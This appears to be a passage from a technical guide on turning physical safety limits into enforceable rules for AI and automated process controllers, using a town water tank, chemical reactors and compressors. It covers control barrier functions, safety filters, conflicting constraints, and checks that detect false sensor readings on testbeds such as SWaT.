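The swing equation gives the margin needed between a turbine's trip speed and its maximum safe speed. A turbine generator with an inertia constant of 5 seconds that suddenly loses its full load accelerates by about 10% of its normal speed each second. If the steam valve takes 0.3 seconds to close, the speed rises by up to another 3% after the trip. A rotor that must never exceed 115% of normal speed therefore needs a trip at 112% or lower, and lower still to allow for steam already past the valve.

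A centrifugal compressor uses a spinning wheel to push gas to a higher pressure. If the flow falls too low for that pressure, gas rushes backwards through the machine, the pressure drops, forward flow resumes and the cycle repeats. This cycle, called surge, can wreck bearings and seals. No single reading marks the boundary at which surge begins. Bloch (2006), in *A Practical Guide to Compressor Technology*, describes the boundary at a given speed and inlet condition as a combination of maximum head (the energy that the compressor gives each kilogram of gas) and minimum flow.

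Suppose that a compressor surges when its flow, in cubic metres an hour, falls below

$$Q_{\text{surge}} = 4{,}000\sqrt{h/40},$$

where $h$ is the head in kilojoules per kilogram. At a head of 40 the minimum flow is 4,000, and at 90 it is 6,000. A flow of 5,000 is safe in one case and causes surge in the other. With a 10% margin, the controller should keep the flow above 4,400 at the lower head and 6,600 at the higher. A fixed minimum of 6,600 would be safe at both but would force the machine to compress 50% more gas than necessary at the lower head.

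The usual protection against surge is a valve that sends some compressed gas back to the inlet to keep the flow up. This wastes energy, as Bloch notes, so a controller designed to save energy will tend to run close to the surge boundary.

The boundary also moves. McMillan's *Centrifugal and Axial Compressor Control* (2024) has separate compressor maps for summer, spring and winter. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Protecting high pressure centrifugal compressors*, changed inlet conditions can introduce an error of more than 30% in a high-pressure machine, three times the usual margin. Dirt on the blades can also move the boundary towards the normal operating points (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2023). If dirt raises the minimum flow in the example by 12%, the compressor surges at a flow of 4,480 when running at the lower head, so the 4,400 limit no longer protects it.

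Vibration limits are not enough to protect compressors from surge. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Myth* explains that many compressors surge suddenly, without earlier vibration, and that any warning tends to come too late for the control system to respond. Vibration limits are still useful for catching worn bearings and unbalanced rotors.

### How engineers find the bounds

Nobody could have found the Louisville bound by reading the nameplate. Engineers look for such bounds with structured hazard analysis, and the most common method in chemical plants is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team from several disciplines goes through the process one part at a time and uses guide words to ask what could deviate. For the cooled reactor this might give:

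| Guide word | Deviation | Bound for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| No | No coolant flow | Stop the feed |
| More | Ingredient enters too fast | Cap the feed at the spare cooling capacity |
| Less | Stirrer slows and ingredients separate | Feed only while the stirrer is running at speed |
| Other than | Wrong ingredient in the tank | Open the feed valve only after an identity check |

A HAZOP depends on what the team knows. The 2008 study at Louisville listed a failed vent valve as a cause of high pressure but missed the decomposition of the sugar. It recommended testing two other ingredients, which led to a test of one complete recipe in 2012. That test showed a large rise in temperature and pressure. The company enlarged the relief systems on the two reactors that made that product but tested no other recipes. In 2021 it did no new hazard analysis when it installed the reactor that later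 exploded, because the design copied an existing reactor.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the controller's commands. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. In one chemical accident, engineers had programmed a computer to sound an alarm and leave all valves as they were if it received a fault signal. The computer received a signal about low gearbox oil just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. It therefore held the water at its low initial flow, and the reactor overheated.

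The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each device and what information comes back. They then ask when each command would be unsafe. Slides hosted by IPA, a Japanese government technology agency, apply this to a reactor with a water valve and a catalyst valve, and use four questions. For the cooling water, they lead to answers like these:

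- **Not giving the command:** the controller adds catalyst without opening the water valve.
- **Giving the command:** it closes the water valve while the reaction is under way.
- **Wrong time or order:** it opens the catalyst valve before the water valve.
- **Wrong duration:** it stops the water before the reaction has finished.

The last step is to look for reasons the controller might do this. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes. This suits AI control well, since a learned controller can issue a harmful command without a hardware fault. HAZOP is better at exposing what the chemicals and equipment might do, so an engineer has good reason to use it alongside STPA. Setting the safety integrity level of each resulting safeguard, which specifies how reliable it must be, is a separate decision.

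Both methods also reveal hazards that no single process measurement captures. A tank of the wrong ingredient can have the right temperature, pressure and level until the plant mixes it with something else. The bound then has to be a condition on an action, such as keeping the valve closed until a laboratory test or barcode scan has confirmed the contents. This check can still fail if the label is wrong. Special pipe connections that fit only one material give further protection.

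A person in an unexpected place is a similar problem. A light curtain detects someone crossing it but not someone who has already walked through and is standing behind a machine. If a colleague then resets the curtain, the controller gets the same readings as it would from an empty cell. ISO's standard therefore requires extra measures against a restart wherever a whole person can fit inside, such as sensors that cover the floor or a reset button that nobody can reach from inside the cell.

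### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

The bounds for steady production can be wrong or impossible to meet at other times. A compressor starts with no flow, so a low-flow trip would shut it down at every start. Operators open the recycle valve and bypass the trip until flow is established. Many rotors have a critical speed, at which they vibrate strongly, below their normal running speed. If the critical speed is 60% of normal, a controller may need to pass from 55% to 65% within a few seconds and must never settle in between, although this whole range is far below the overspeed limit.

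Chemical reactors have different limits in each phase of a batch. At the start, the main risk may be feeding a reactor that is still too cold, while later it may be a lack of cooling. Zhou and Matias note that a control arrangement suited to one phase can be unsafe in another, and that a fixed timetable can't reliably separate the phases because their timing depends on the materials and available cooling. Slow changes can also be hazardous. When Ball and Gray let the coolant temperature drift by only 0.07 °C a minute in their nitroglycerine model, violent temperature swings set in whether the coolant was warming or cooling.

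Equipment can remain hazardous after it is switched off. HSE warns that insulation can keep a powder drier hot long after shutdown, and leftover powder may then start to decompose. The temperature limit and its alarm therefore have to stay active when the rest of the control system is idle.

During maintenance, safety bounds can no longer assume that people are outside the guard. A technician teaching a robot a new movement has to stand close to it, so a separation distance of half a metre is no use. Instead, the robot moves slowly, commonly at no more than 250 mm/s, so it travels at most 75 mm in 0.3 seconds. The technician also holds an enabling switch that stops the robot when released. For repairs, workers turn off the power and padlock the power switch in the off position, which protects them from any command that software might send.

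Some limits are looser during start-up, so a controller that can declare its own operating mode can loosen its own limits. The mode should come from a key switch or from measurements that the controller can't alter. Any bypass of a trip during start-up also needs a time limit. Otherwise, the compressor's low-flow trip could still be off ten minutes after a two-minute start.

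## Turning a limit into a rule the controller can always obey

"Keep the water below 5 metres" doesn't specify when to close the valve. Because water keeps coming in while the valve closes, the engineer has to work backwards from the limit to find the latest moment the valve can start closing and still keep the water below 5 metres, then write a rule that starts closing it by then.

### When the valve has to start closing

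The town's tank has a floor area of 100 square metres. Suppose that the limit is the overflow at 5.0 metres, that up to 0.5 cubic metres a second can enter, and that the valve closes linearly in 60 seconds. Demand could stop at any time, so the engineer assumes no outflow. The margin then has to cover the following:

- While the valve closes, the inflow averages 0.25 cubic metres a second. This brings in 15 cubic metres and raises the level by 0.15 metres.
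- The valve starts to move 10 seconds after the sensor takes its reading. At full inflow, this delay adds 0.05 metres.
- The sensor may read up to 0.05 metres too low.

Closing must therefore begin when the sensor reads 5.0 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 4.75 metres.

Each input to this calculation is an assumption. If the valve has become stiff and takes 90 seconds to close, the tank can spill 7.5 cubic metres. An engineer who assumes demand never falls below 0.1 cubic metres a second can delay closing the valve until the level reaches 4.81 metres, but if demand does stop, the tank can spill about 6 cubic metres.

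The margin depends heavily on control authority, meaning how strongly and how fast the valve can affect the level. A valve that took ten minutes to close would have to start closing at 3.40 metres, and the town would lose 135 cubic metres of usable storage.

In a whole network, control authority also depends on the pipes. *Stability and Controllability Margins of Water Network Hydraulics* (Taha and Kazma, 2026) includes the inertia of the water, which limits how fast a flow can change. If a pump creates a pressure difference equal to 2 metres of water along a pipe 2 kilometres long and 0.8 metres wide, the flow takes about 100 seconds to reach 0.5 cubic metres a second, even without friction. The EPANET simulator leaves out this inertia, so a controller can change flows faster in simulation than in real pipes. Taha and Kazma also found that changes in demand affected how much pumps could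 influence pressures and flows, so a margin computed for the night may be wrong for the morning peak.

### The invariant region and its boundary

The 4.75-metre threshold is for a fully open valve. When the valve is partly open, less water enters while it closes, so the level can safely be higher. An inflow of $q$ cubic metres a second takes $120q$ seconds to shut off and averages $q/2$ in that time, which adds $0.6q^2$ metres. Leaving out the delay and the sensor error, the controller can prevent an overflow only if

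$$L + 0.6\,q^2 \le 5,$$

where $L$ is the level. The highest safe level is 4.85 metres at full inflow and 4.96 metres at half.

The states that satisfy this inequality are the tank's invariant region. In general, let $x$ be the state of the system, which for the tank means its level and inflow. A set $C$ is an invariant region if some control law, within the limits of the actuators, ensures that

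$$x(0) \in C \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and every assumed disturbance.}$$

The region must also lie inside the operating limits. According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can guarantee its limits for all time if and only if the state is in such a region. If a tank's state is outside the largest such region, no controller can guarantee that the tank will stay within its limits. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that a largest region exists, because the union of two invariant regions is also invariant. It also shows that a region stays invariant if the actuators become stronger or the disturbances smaller.

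Checking the definition directly would mean following every possible trajectory forever. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace a much easier test to the mathematician Nagumo, who published it in the 1940s. In plain words, a system can't leave a region if, at every point on the boundary, it is moving inwards or along the edge. For a system with a controller, this means that at every boundary point some available command must prevent outward movement, even under the worst assumed disturbance. If $h$ is a smooth function that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary, the condition is

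$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } h = 0.$$

The set of all levels up to 5 metres fails this test because, at 5 metres with the valve open, the level is rising by 5 millimetres a second and no command can stop it at once. The region $L + 0.6q^2 \le 5$ passes because, if the valve closes at full speed from any point on the boundary, the $0.6q^2$ term falls exactly as fast as the level rises. The tank's state then moves along the boundary, and the level reaches 5 metres just as the valve shuts.

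### Slowing down before the boundary

Nagumo's condition restricts the controller only at the boundary. With an ideal valve that acts instantly, it would allow full inflow up to 5 metres and then require the valve to slam shut. A control barrier function spreads the braking over the approach. For this ideal valve, let $h = 5 - L$, the remaining space in metres. The rule is that $h$ may not shrink faster than $\alpha h$:

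$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The balance relation for the tank gives $dh/dt = -(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})/A$, where $A$ is the floor area. Substituting this turns the rule into a limit on the inflow:

$$q_{\text{in}} \le q_{\text{out}} + A\,\alpha\,(5 - L).$$

At 4.8 metres with $\alpha$ = 0.01 per second, the controller may let in the outflow plus 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 cubic metres a second. With no outflow, the limits are:

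| Level (m) | Permitted inflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.5, the most the valve can pass |
| 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | 0 |

If the controller always uses the full allowance above 4.5 metres, the remaining space halves every 69 seconds and never quite reaches zero.

Ames and colleagues explain that some earlier barrier conditions did not let $h$ decrease at all. Under such a condition, the level in this tank could never rise, even when the tank was nearly empty.

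A larger $\alpha$ lets the tank fill at full speed for longer but then requires the controller to cut the inflow more sharply. At 0.1 per second, the rule has no effect below 4.95 metres. At 0.001 per second, it restricts the inflow at every level and allows even a half-full tank only 0.25 cubic metres a second.

The less often the controller acts, the smaller $\alpha$ must also be. At 4.8 metres, an inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a second fills the remaining space in 100 seconds, so a controller with $\alpha$ = 0.01 must update its command at least that often. The heating agent in Darmstadt acts every 180 seconds, and at that interval $\alpha$ could be at most about 0.0056. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives a version of the rule for controllers that act at intervals, under which the remaining space may shrink by at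 most a fixed fraction at each step.

### What changes when the valve takes time to close

The real valve can cut the inflow by at most 0.0083 cubic metres a second, each second. With no outflow and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the permitted inflow never falls faster than 0.005, so the valve can keep up. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the rule has no effect until the water reaches 4.95 metres. The valve then takes 60 seconds to close and lets in another 15 cubic metres, of which 10 spill.

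A sudden fall in demand can make the controller break the rule even with a small $\alpha$. Suppose the level is 4.95 metres and customers are drawing 0.3 cubic metres a second. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the controller may let in 0.35. If demand stops, the permitted inflow drops at once to 0.05, but the valve takes 42 seconds to close, so the tank overflows. The outflow in the formula should therefore be the lowest that could occur while the valve is closing, which may be well below the current reading.

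The underlying difficulty is that the command now sets how fast the valve moves, not how much water enters. It has no immediate effect on the rate at which the level rises and acts only on the second derivative. The rule then has to include that derivative. In the form used by Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, it is

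$$\frac{d^2h}{dt^2} + (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\frac{dh}{dt} + \lambda_1\lambda_2 h \ge 0,$$

where the two $\lambda$ values play the part of $\alpha$. With no outflow, the rate of change of the inflow, $v$, must satisfy

$$v \le A\lambda_1\lambda_2(5 - L) - (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\,q.$$

If both $\lambda$ values are 0.01 and the tank is at 4.8 metres with an inflow of 0.2, then $v$ may be at most −0.002, so the valve must already be closing at a minimum of about a quarter of its full speed. The guarantee also requires $q$ to be no greater than $A\lambda_1(5 - L)$ at the start.

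A rule written this way can still require the valve to move faster than it can. If both $\lambda$ values are 0.05, a tank at 4.9 metres with the valve fully open is a permitted starting point, but the rule requires the valve to close at three times its maximum speed. Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for one rule at a time, which is to set every actuator to whichever of its limits helps most, assume the worst disturbance, and check whether the inequality holds. They also show that each further lag between the command and the equipment adds another derivative to the rule. The same limit on frequency or voltage can therefore need a different rule after someone changes the controllers beneath the AI.

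Ames and colleagues describe another approach that starts from an emergency manoeuvre. The engineer defines $h$ as the smallest margin that would occur if the controller began the manoeuvre now. For the tank, the manoeuvre is closing the valve at full speed, and the smallest margin is $5 - L - 0.6q^2$, which gives the exact invariant region found above. The approach is attractive because engineers often already know what they would do in an emergency. However, a poor manoeuvre gives a needlessly small region, and the calculation becomes difficult for systems with many variables.

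### Changing a command as little as possible

Once the limit is an inequality on the command, a safety filter can apply it to whatever the AI proposes. It looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one:

$$\text{minimise } \|u - u_{\text{AI}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to every rule and every actuator limit.}$$

This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. With the ideal valve at 4.8 metres and no outflow, a request for 0.15 cubic metres a second passes unchanged, and a request for 0.4 is reduced to 0.2.

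With several actuators, the closest command can be an odd choice. Suppose two pumps feed the tank, the AI's command is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, and the rule limits only their total, to 0.2. Minimizing the sum of squared changes cuts each pump by 0.1, which stops the second one completely. If that pump draws from the cleaner source, the engineer would want to weight changes to it more heavily.

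### When no command satisfies every rule

A minimum and a maximum for the same quantity need not conflict. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, some command always satisfies both, but the proof does not account for actuator limits, which real pumps have.

Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a laboratory-scale water tower that must hold between 28 and 155 litres. The upper limit prevents overflow, and the lower one keeps a reserve for emergencies such as fires. Two pumps can together supply 10 litres a minute. If demand rises to 15 litres a minute, a full tower reaches its reserve in about 25 minutes, and no pump command can then meet demand without drawing on the reserve. The tower must hold at least 78 litres at the start of a ten-minute peak to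 get through it with the reserve intact.

To protect the wells, the benchmark also limits daily pumping to half of the pumps' capacity, so running both at full speed uses up the allowance in 12 hours. If average demand exceeds half the pumps' capacity, no schedule can protect both the wells and the fire reserve without cutting off some customers.

The town's tank can have a similar conflict. Suppose the fire service requires 360 cubic metres of water, a depth of 3.6 metres, and peak demand is 0.5 cubic metres a second. The inlet must be fully open to hold the level during the peak, so if demand stops suddenly, the tank will keep filling until the valve closes. With the ten-minute valve, preventing an overflow requires a reading of at most 3.40 metres, so no level satisfies both bounds during the peak. With the 60-second valve, every reading between 3.65 and 4.75 metres satisfies both. Buying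 the faster valve removes the conflict, which is better than deciding which bound to break.

Rules can also come into conflict while each one still looks easy to meet. In one of Yang and He's simulations, a drone has to stay within 500 metres of each of two fixed stations as it flies away from them. After half a second under the usual least-change command, the drone could still brake hard enough for either station alone, but not for both. Braking for one station can include some sideways thrust, which works against braking for the other.

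They fix this by computing how much room the best available command leaves for the tightest rule, and starting to adjust before that margin reaches zero. In 20 simulated flights near the edge of communication range, the usual method ran out of permitted commands every time. The new method intervened one to two seconds earlier and completed all 20. But it checks only one step ahead, so it can't guarantee that a permitted command will always exist.

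Retuning the rule may not help either. For one type of bound, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that if the rule is impossible to satisfy somewhere in the safe set, raising $\alpha$ can't fix it, even if the actuators have no limits.

### Ranking, penalties and load shedding

Some conflicts between bounds remain after the engineer has improved the equipment. For example, a sensor may detect contamination in the only main that supplies a district. Closing the main keeps the contaminated water out of people's homes, but it leaves the hydrants dry and can let in dirty groundwater. Leaving it open maintains the pressure but lets people drink contaminated water. No valve position satisfies the bounds on both pressure and contamination, so someone has to decide in advance what the controller should do.

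One option is to rank the rules strictly, so that the controller satisfies the most important one first, then comes as close as it can to the next. This is easy to explain and audit. *Optimal Pump Control for Water Distribution Networks via Data-based Distributional Robustness* (2020) uses a strict ranking for a model of Barcelona's network, in which two tanks could require opposite commands from the same pump. The pump follows the level in the tank with priority. But a strict ranking ignores the size of each violation. If preventing overflow ranks above keeping the fire reserve, the controller will give up any amount of reserve to avoid spilling one litre.

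Penalties allow for proportion. The engineer adds a slack variable $\xi$, the amount by which the command may break a rule, and charges for using it:

$$\text{minimise } (u - u_{\text{AI}})^2 + \kappa\,\xi^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \le u_{\text{permitted}} + \xi, \;\; \xi \ge 0.$$

The program now always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the solution may not be safe. The solution can break the rule even when the valve could satisfy it. If the AI commands 0.4 cubic metres a second at 4.8 metres and $\kappa$ is 9, the result is 0.22 instead of 0.2. If the AI still commands 0.4 when the tank is full, 40 litres a second will flow in. Making the penalty proportional to $\xi$ instead of $\xi^2$ avoids these violations if the penalty is large enough.

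The engineer should therefore use slack only where a rule may be relaxed. Ames and colleagues apply it to the performance target and keep the safety rule strict. Where a safety rule does need slack, the smallest possible slack measures how much control authority is missing. An alarm should report that value, since Kushwaha and Biron warn that slack can hide errors in the model.

Another penalty rises steeply as the water level in the tank approaches its limits. *Economic Predictive Control with Periodic Horizon for Water Distribution Networks* (2023) tested this penalty on a model of the network in Randers, Denmark, and the tank levels stayed within their limits. A less cautious setting would risk breaking those limits, according to the paper.

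Load shedding gives the controller another action. If the water tower's customers cut their use from 15 to 10 litres a minute, the pumps can keep up and the reserve is safe again. Power grids do the same when relays disconnect customers at 49.0 Hz. On the 40 GW example system, disconnecting the first 5% of load removes 2 GW. Physics determines roughly how much load to disconnect, but not which customers. A fixed list is simple but cuts off the same districts every time, while rotating the cuts shares the burden but takes more switching. Either way, someone has to decide whether to exempt hospitals, and whether to give the same exemption to people on ventilators at home.

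Ranking the bounds is a value judgment, because an engineer cannot measure how many litres of spilled water are worth one litre of fire reserve. Penalty weights set this trade-off even if nobody discusses it. Suppose two rules together require 0.1 cubic metres a second more than the pumps can provide. With squared penalties weighted 9 to 1, the program lets the first rule fall short by 0.01 cubic metres a second and the second by 0.09. A programmer who chose those weights to make the software run smoothly has also decided how much fire protection the town gives up.

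The people responsible for the consequences should make that choice in writing before an emergency. For the contaminated main, this means at least the water utility, the health authority and the fire service. If the contaminant is bacterial, they may keep the water flowing and tell people to boil it. Boiling doesn't remove most chemicals, so they may close the main if the contaminant is a toxic chemical, unless a building in the district is on fire.

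## Measuring the bounded quantity and detecting false readings

A controller that keeps a tank below 5 metres acts on a sensor reading. If the reading is wrong, the tank can overflow even though the controller obeys every rule. The valve rule for the town's tank allowed for a sensor that reads up to 0.05 metres too low and for a 10-second delay. Someone has to justify both allowances and notice when the sensor gets worse than the rule allows for.

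### How readings go wrong

Waves and electrical noise make a level reading scatter around the true value. Averaging reduces this scatter by a factor equal to the square root of the number of readings, so if single readings scatter by 20 mm, the average of 100 scatters by 2 mm. But averaging adds delay. With one reading a second and the tank filling at 5 mm a second, the average of the last 100 readings matches the level about 50 seconds ago. It is therefore 0.25 metres too low, which is five times the allowance for sensor error.

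Some delay comes from the instrument. A reactor's thermometer usually sits in a protective metal pocket, which takes time to warm up. If the pocket lags by 30 seconds and the reactor is warming at 6 °C a minute, the thermometer reads 3 °C low. The error grows with the rate of temperature change, so it is largest during a runaway reaction.

Drift is a slow change in the instrument, for example as deposits build up on a chlorine probe, and averaging does not remove it. A level sensor that drifts by 2 mm a week uses up a 50 mm allowance in 25 weeks. Someone has to recalibrate the sensor before then, and even earlier if the allowance also has to cover noise.

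An accurate instrument in the wrong place can mislead as badly as an inaccurate one. In the Iberian blackout, the relay near Granada measured the voltage on one side of a transformer, but the grid's limit applied to the other side.

### Estimating a quantity that no sensor measures

A balance relation lets an engineer combine several imperfect instruments into a better estimate. For the tank, software predicts the level from its last estimate and the metered flows, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

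$$\hat L = L_{\text{pred}} + K\,(L_{\text{sensor}} - L_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sensor}}^2}.$$

Each $\sigma$ is the typical size of an error. If the prediction is typically wrong by 10 mm and the sensor by 20 mm, $K$ is 0.2. A prediction of 4.60 metres and a reading of 4.64 metres then give an estimate of 4.608 metres, with a typical error of 9 mm. The Kalman filter, the best-known method of this kind, repeats the calculation and updates $K$ at every step.

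The formula assumes the prediction's errors are random. Suppose the inlet meter misses 3.3% of the full inflow, so the level rises 1 cm a minute faster than predicted. If the software updates once a minute and keeps $K$ at 0.2, its estimate settles 4 cm below the true level, although the sensor alone would be right on average.

The same approach can estimate something that no instrument measures, such as the amount of unreacted ingredient in a chemical reactor. Suppose the plant has fed in 2,000 kg of the ingredient, and each kilogram releases 1 megajoule when it reacts. The flow and warming of the cooling water indicate that it has removed 1,600 megajoules, and the reactor's temperature has not changed, so about 400 kg must still be unreacted. If the mixture has the same heat capacity as 5 tonnes of water, that 400 kg could raise its temperature by 19 °C. If the instruments overstate the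 heat removed by 5%, the true amount unreacted is 476 kg and the possible rise is 23 °C. The percentage error in the estimate is much larger than 5% because the estimate is the difference between two large numbers.

A bound should apply to the worst value that fits the readings, not to the best estimate. If two level sensors in a water tank read 4.60 and 4.72 metres, the rule against overflow should use 4.72, and the rule that keeps a reserve for firefighting should use 4.60. For contaminants that only a laboratory can measure, the range of possible values may stay wide for months.

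### Checking sensors against one another

An estimator reconciles conflicting instrument readings, but a large disagreement is also evidence that one of the instruments is wrong. At the full inflow of 0.5 cubic metres a second, 1,800 cubic metres enter the town's tank in an hour, while customers draw most of it off. A 1% error in the inlet meter amounts to 18 cubic metres, or 0.18 metres of level over the tank's 100 square metres. After an hour, a discrepancy smaller than this is indistinguishable from ordinary meter error.

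Comparing over a longer period helps only up to a point. If the level sensor can misjudge a change by 0.05 metres and the outlet meter is perfect, the smallest leak that the check can reliably reveal is:

| Period compared | Smallest leak revealed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 13.3 litres a second |
| 1 hour | 6.4 litres a second |
| 1 day | 5.1 litres a second |

The level sensor's error matters less over a longer period, but the meter's error keeps accumulating, so a leak of under 5 litres a second (432 cubic metres a day) can go undetected indefinitely.

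Fitting the relation to past data can remove a constant meter error. Much of the research on this uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It opened in 2015, covers about 90 square metres and treats raw water in six stages, according to *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024). For its first tank, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, obtained this relation from the plant's records:

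$$\hat L_t = L_{t-1} + 0.192\,q_{\text{in}} - 0.197\,q_{\text{out}} + 0.009.$$

Conservation of water requires the two factors to be equal, since both convert a flow into a change of level in the same tank. The 2.6% gap probably comes from the meters and noise. A fitted relation can be tighter than the theoretical one, but any leak that existed when the plant recorded the data then counts as normal.

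Their system, GeCo, then adds up the mismatches between readings $x$ and predictions $\hat x$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |x_t - \hat x_t| - \delta).$$

The allowance $\delta$ covers normal errors, and an alarm sounds when $S$ passes a threshold. In one SWaT attack, the level reading rose by a false 1 mm every second. With an assumed allowance of 0.5 mm and a threshold of 10 mm, $S$ would reach the threshold in 20 seconds. A single 5 mm spike would add 4.5 mm when it appeared and another 4.5 when the reading returned to normal, so $S$ would peak at 9 mm, just below the threshold, and then fall. But a false rise of 0.2 mm a second is below the allowance, so it would add nothing to $S$, and after an hour the reading would be 0.72 metres wrong. The hourly balance would easily reveal that error, so a plant needs both fast and slow checks.

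Checks that ignore earlier readings may be useless. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) tested rules of the kind engineers write, such as comparing inflow with change in level and valve position with flow. Applied to each instant separately, the rules detected no attacks in either of two datasets. When the software also tracked how long mismatches lasted, it detected 57% of the attacks in HAI, a dataset from an industrial testbed, with 20 false alarms across five recordings. Of the readings it flagged, 63% belonged to an attack (precision), and it flagged 40% of all attack readings (recall).

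The same rules did worse on BATADAL, which has hourly data from a water distribution network. They detected 60% of the attacks, but precision fell to 13% and recall to 25%. The average delay was 30 readings, or 30 hours.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A check that runs every second runs 86,400 times a day. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the check averages almost one false alarm a day, and a plant with 200 such checks gets about 170 a day. If a real attack or serious sensor fault happens once in ten years, even a single check that detects every such event would raise about 3,150 false alarms for each real one. Frequent false alarms tire operators and reduce their trust in the system, as *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) warns.

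Requiring two failures in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a meter that reads 1% high now will probably do so a second later. With independent errors, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 1 in 10 billion, or one in about 300 years.

The false-alarm rate can also change after installation. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how unusual the prediction errors of five detectors were, and set a threshold that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded. On later normal data from SWaT, 78 to 80% of the readings exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors, and 1.3% did for the fifth, GeCo.

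Updating the definition of normal can fix this, but the detector may then learn to treat an attack as normal. When Shi and colleagues kept updating it for the GeCo detector on the SWaT dataset, the chance that an attack reading looked more unusual than a normal one fell from 89% to 52%, barely better than chance. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, they got the best average result by updating only where a screening test suggested that normal behaviour had shifted.

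### Where the relations come from

Engineers can write the relations from the plant's design, but this is slow. According to Wolsing and colleagues, experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. Individual rules are easier to write, but they often ignore noise. On WADI, a water distribution testbed related to SWaT, one engineer's rule required a valve to be off whenever a tank level read below 60. The rule caused 55 false positives, but with a threshold of 59.04 it caused none.

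Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) developed the second version in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, mining such rules from data. The SWaT records cover seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks, at one reading a second. Their software searched the normal days for if-then rules that held without exception and found 17,737. These rules flagged 79% of the attack readings and 0.12% of the normal ones, while 38 rules written by engineers flagged 76% and 0.51%. Over a normal day, the mined rules would falsely flag about 100 seconds and the engineers' rules about 440.

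Language models can also propose invariants, since plant documents describe how the equipment fits together. *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used several models to list the devices in the documents, group related measurements and propose equations without numerical factors. The models proposed 80 different relations for SWaT and 74 for WADI. Only 38 and 12 of these, respectively, passed a statistical test against the plants' records, so the documents alone were a poor guide. The software then fits each surviving equation to a moving window of at least ten minutes and raises an alarm when the fit suddenly worsens.

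The table compares results on SWaT. Wolsing and colleagues supplied the first three rows, including their rerun of Feng and colleagues' method.

| Relations | Precision | Recall | Attacks detected | Separate false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 rules written by engineers | 92.1% | 69.2% | 53% | 3 |
| Mined if-then rules (Feng and colleagues) | 97.3% | 69.1% | 86% | 182 |
| Mined equations (GeCo) | 94.8% | 79.0% | 86% | 4 |
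| Equations from documents (InvarLLM) | 42.5% | 22.0% | 81% | 0 |

The engineers' rules look better than they did at first because Wolsing and colleagues dropped 16 of the original 63 for raising too many false alerts. Another 14 were duplicates.

Precision and recall here count individual readings, which can be very misleading. The mined if-then rules had the highest precision despite having by far the most false alarms, because each alarm was short. InvarLLM's paper reports 100% precision, but that figure counts whole alarms, all 22 of which overlapped an attack. Recall is no more reliable. One attack of more than ten hours makes up 63% of the attack readings in SWaT, so software that detected only that attack would have 63% recall. The last two columns and the delay matter most to an operator.

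InvarLLM's alarms stopped in the middle of that long attack because the equation fitted the falsified readings well once the window contained nothing else. A controller that resumed using the readings when the alarms stopped would have been acting on false data.

Results on WADI were mostly weaker. GeCo had 32% recall and 93% precision, while InvarLLM had 68% recall and 42% precision. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that another detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell from 0.83 on SWaT to 0.62 on WADI.

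The person who receives an alarm also has to understand it. Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alarms to six people who work with industrial systems. The six explained 17 of 18 attack cases correctly, but only three recognised a false alarm as false.

Many of the mined rules describe how the plant's control program behaved when the data was recorded, rather than the plant's physics. An example is the rule "when this level is low, that valve is off." An AI controller that uses the valve differently will break this rule without doing any harm. A tank's balance relation holds under any controller, so it is the safer basis for checking the sensors that an AI depends on.

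### Relations that depend on the operating state

A rule that has to hold at all times must be loose enough for every phase of operation. The water level in the town's tank can rise or fall by up to 5 mm a second, depending on the valve and demand, so a reading that rises by 1 mm a second satisfies that limit. But if the inlet valve is shut, the level shouldn't rise at all, so either the reading is wrong or the valve is leaking.

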